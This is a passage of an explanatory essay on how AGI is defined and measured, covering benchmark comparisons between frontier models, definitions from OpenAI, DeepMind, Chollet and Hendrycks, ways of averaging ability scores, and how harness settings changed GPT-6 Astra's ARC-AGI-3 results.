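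| 4.2, four days later | 55 | 57 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

The company had dropped a test that had become too easy and added several others. This was enough to eliminate a five-point lead.

The two models had different strengths. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that Astra scored 64.6 per cent on a test of scientific computing, compared with Fable's 52.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable led 65.0 to 57.2. As with Clark's nutcracker and its relatives, ranking them requires deciding how much each task counts. Their successors roughly tie on the Epoch index, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as many assignments as Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of legal work.

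Abilities are uneven within a single field too. *HumanSightBench* (2026) divides vision into 21 abilities, such as counting and recognising colours. GPT-6 Astra was the outright leader in 11, but two other models together led in seven. The general factor is therefore most useful for comparing models from different generations, where the newer one is better at almost everything, and much less useful for choosing between the best models available at the same time.

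Models also have difficulty with different things than people do. Haznitrama and colleagues compared versions of Raven's matrices in pictures and in text. People averaged 81 per cent on the pictures but only about 44 per cent on the text, while models generally did better on the text. In the box-searching task, people mostly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. Models had a full record of their moves but often failed to use it properly. Lewis remarks that a scientist who was a bat would find human vision astonishing and human echolocation atrocious, so whether a set of abilities looks uneven depends on whose abilities are the standard.

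The gaps can still be surprising by human standards. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and requires counting those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered all four correctly on every repeated try. By this stricter standard, the five models averaged 86 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly only 89 per cent of the time if its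 errors were independent. But all five could solve every group of questions at least some of the time, so their remaining problem was consistency.

Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual questions than with text questions.

Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. It leaves out the many easy questions that all five could answer reliably, so it does not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The results do show that the same models can meet or miss a standard depending on how success is measured. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, the five best models all pass when they get one try at each question, but their average score falls below 90 per cent when they have to be right every time.

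## Definitions that name their tasks and their standard

Benchmark scores can show whether a system is an AGI only if someone has chosen the tasks and set a pass mark. Several definitions cover only jobs that people do, skills that people can learn or abilities that psychologists measure, rather than all problems. This makes them testable in principle, but the result can still depend on details that the definitions leave out.

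### Work that people get paid for

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The tasks are paid work, and the standard is to beat human workers. Aguilera Briones points out that this does not specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision the system may have, or how much time and money it may use.

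"Most" is ambiguous too. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $10 an hour and 40 nurses who earn $30 an hour, and a program outperforms people only at clerical work. The program has mastered 60 per cent of the work measured by hours, but 33 per cent measured by wages. If competition from the program then cuts clerical pay to $1 an hour, its share by wages falls to about 5 per cent, although the program is as good as before. One remedy is to name a date, as some forecasters do by asking when AI will be able to do more than 90 per cent of the jobs that existed in 2025, whether or not employers adopt it.

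A company that wants to claim AGI can pick whichever way of counting tasks favours its system, and it can test only the parts of a job that are easy to score. If a program beats people at nine of a clerk's ten tasks, the employer may still need the clerk for the tenth.

### Levels instead of a threshold

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a framework by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, which rises from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". The other is generality, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. Autonomy has a separate scale and does not affect the level. According to Aguilera Briones, the framework placed leading language models at "Emerging AGI", while "Competent AGI" is closest to what most earlier writers meant by the term.

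The framework ties its levels to percentiles of human performance, which depend on the comparison group. A program that knows a hundred words of Finnish probably translates it better than 95 per cent of the world's adults, but worse than any professional translator. The framework also sets requirements for a future set of tests but does not specify the tests. A developer could therefore raise a system's level by comparing it with unskilled people, or make it look more general by choosing tasks that seem varied but need the same skills.

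### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. The measure accounts for what the system starts with (its priors), how much experience it gets, and how different the test is from that experience. Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. The first is more intelligent by this measure, unless its programmers built the winning strategy into it.

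Chollet still has to choose a range of tasks, and he chooses those that people can handle. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run tests based on these ideas, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The word "any" makes this definition very strict, because a system fails if people learn even one skill more efficiently.

It is also unclear whether a language model's training should count as experience or as a prior. If it counts as experience, the model is far less efficient than a child, who learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words. If it counts as a prior, like the brain structure a child inherits from evolution, the model looks much more efficient. Neither choice is obviously right, since the training text contains both general knowledge and a lot of practice at particular tasks.

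People usually game such a test by practising on similar puzzles. ARC Prize keeps some of its puzzles private and replaces the test when systems master it. Its second version, ARC-AGI-2, lasted only briefly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the foundation's annual competition rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91 per cent in 2026. Aguilera Briones notes that scores on successive versions are not directly comparable, and that critics suspect the puzzles measure skill at that kind of puzzle. Defenders reply that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must lack something important.

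### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, gives the most detailed of these definitions. It requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To test this, the paper adapts the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities and gives up to 10 points for each of ten abilities, with a total of 100 meaning AGI.

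| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The paper divides each ability into smaller parts and gives some of them odd weights. Moving a mouse pointer quickly, which an examiner can test by asking for as many circles as possible in 20 seconds, is worth one point. Planning, which the paper illustrates with a 14-day trip through three cities with limited flights, is also worth one point, so a developer could gain as much by improving either skill.

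Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but no fixed set of questions, so that examiners can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train on the questions. It also means that two examiners can give the same system different scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. A score of 100 requires mastery of every ability on the list, and many people with degrees would score lower.

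Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to hide the lack of another. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a long record of earlier conversations, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web. They think such workarounds give a false impression of generality. They have a practical argument, because rereading everything becomes slow and takes a lot of computation as weeks of work accumulate. But if a model could use a written record to remember everything it needed with a reasonable amount of time and computation, it is hard to see why this should not count, since people also use diaries to remember things.

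### Whether strength can make up for weakness

GPT-5 scored 57 despite getting zero for storing memories, because the points are added together and strong abilities can make up for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Another option is to combine the scores differently. Suppose a system scores 100 per cent on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth. The arithmetic mean is 90 per cent, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is 0. When the weakest score is above 0, the harmonic mean, which divides ten by the sum of 1/score, penalises low scores even more heavily than the geometric mean.

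| Score on the weakest ability (the other nine at 100) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these as three cases of one formula:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + ... + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the less a strong ability can make up for a weak one. Fourati does not choose a single value but averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24, compared with arithmetic means of 27 and 58. (The 58 is a slightly different figure for GPT-5 from the 57 above.)

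Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits what a system can do with the rest. In support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages on different tests to match.

The measure also has a technical problem. Fourati replaces scores of 0 with a tiny positive number so that a single 0 doesn't make the geometric mean 0. GPT-5's geometric mean is therefore 16, but it would be 8 if the tiny number were a thousand times smaller. The replacement also makes the measure easy to game. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 1 per cent, its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 39, while its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point.

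Strict averages can also give the wrong answer about people. A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth might score 0 for hearing, which would make their geometric mean 0 however well they did on everything else, but this wouldn't mean they lack general intelligence. How much a weakness matters depends on the work, so a definition has to specify which abilities are indispensable, which a formula that treats all ten alike cannot do.

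### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* sets three criteria for a useful definition. It must be feasible, so that a system could meet it in principle; consistent, so that anything that meets it is general; and assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. Goldfeder and colleagues find that every definition they examine fails at least one criterion. They reject OpenAI's as impossible to assess because the list of tasks to test would keep growing, and Chollet's and Hendrycks's as inconsistent because both use people as the model of generality.

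Feasibility and assessability are sensible requirements. The consistency criterion depends on reading "general" as "universal", but people rarely use the word that way in other contexts. A general practitioner, for example, does not treat every disease. The objection to OpenAI's definition is also less serious than it looks, because an examiner can test a random sample of a long list and fix the list on a given date.

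One proposed alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. An SAI can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. The measure of progress is how quickly it learns. SAI does not have to be good at everything at once, so it can specialise as needed. It still includes a wider range of tasks than OpenAI's definition, which covers most paid work.

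The word "useful" is meant to exclude countless pointless tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues admit they have not defined it precisely. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards and say the choice hardly affects their argument, but it does affect which systems count as SAI. Suppose one system can learn to detect a disease that affects only very poor people, using a signal no human can perceive, and another can learn to predict share prices from data no human could process. The second skill may be more useful if judged by what buyers would pay, but a public vote might favour the first. Although SAI avoids the word "general", someone must still decide which tasks matter and how much.

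### One system under several definitions

GPT-6 Astra, the model that led Brockman and Huang to say that AGI had arrived, is a useful test case for these definitions. At its launch in September 2026, Brockman told reporters that people may look back on this as roughly the time when AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that Huang's post also promoted the Nvidia chips OpenAI had used to develop Astra, and that he had recently called the term AGI effectively meaningless. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such announcement that year.

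Since neither gave a definition, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed. These included Turing's imitation game, a test in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality. For some tests, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. Astra's scores on recent benchmarks ranged from 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

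The society also raised the question of which system deserves the credit. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check, so the proof is not evidence that Astra could have found it. But OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so the two models might count together under that definition.

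The evidence leaves each of the main definitions unsettled for a different reason.

| Definition | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | What a verdict still needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Scores on many work-related benchmarks | A comparison with workers across most paid work |
| *Levels of AGI* | The same benchmarks | An agreed set of tasks and a comparison group |
| ARC Prize's definition | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | Tests of other skills that people can learn |
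| *A Definition of AGI* | None on the project's website, which covers only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | A score for each of the ten abilities |
| SAI | Fewer moves than typical people on most levels of ARC-AGI-3 | A list of useful tasks |

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on professional tasks, so it is relevant to the company's own definition of AGI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra.

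### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores measured

The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort.

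| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The adapter runs were also cheaper. The one that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run without the adapter that scored 62.7 per cent.

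The same thing had happened with an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness had also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, responded that general-purpose settings available to all users are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not.

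For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, since all of them get the same interface. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

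The human standard is ambiguous too. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the games, but this does not mean that every person can solve them all. The score also depends on how many moves a player needs, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would get 48 per cent on the public games. Human level could therefore mean a score of either 100 or 48 per cent.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently once it starts playing, which many people had expected to remain a human advantage. But the move count excludes everything Astra learned in training, which Chollet's definition would include as either a prior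 or experience.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it thinks an AGI should be able to solve them in the standard harness as well. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came a little closer to doing so. Faisal reports that it scored 100 per cent with an adapter, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 per cent for the standard harness.

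### Whether people must agree on a definition first

Some researchers thought AI had crossed the threshold before Astra. In early 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence and that the evidence was clear. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the article as an example of the confusion over the term AGI. They object that language alone is not enough for intelligence, and mention the coffee test to show how well people adapt to unfamiliar surroundings. Better language scores would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over whether a system can have human-level intelligence if it cannot find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

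Aguilera Briones concluded in June 2026 that people have to settle on a definition of AGI before they can judge whether it has arrived, and rated definitions on five criteria to help them choose: whether competent examiners can agree on the result, and whether the definition fixes a broad range of tasks in advance, is explicit about autonomy, names a precise standard of comparison, and keeps the same meaning over time. The definitions based on learning efficiency and on human psychological tests each got the top rating on three criteria, while OpenAI's got a middling rating on all five. The ratings depend on what the definition is for. For example, someone who wanted an early warning of danger might prefer a definition that sometimes raises a false alarm.

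The assessment separately records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who can change the rules. Huang's interest in selling chips is a good reason to want someone else to choose the test, though it does not make the claim about Astra false.

People do not always need to agree on a definition of AGI. If Brockman had named a definition, others could have checked the claim against it even if they preferred a different one. Agreement matters most when a law or contract depends on the word, as in the reported deal between OpenAI and Microsoft. A contract that promised payment for a certain score on ARC-AGI-3 would also have to name the harness.
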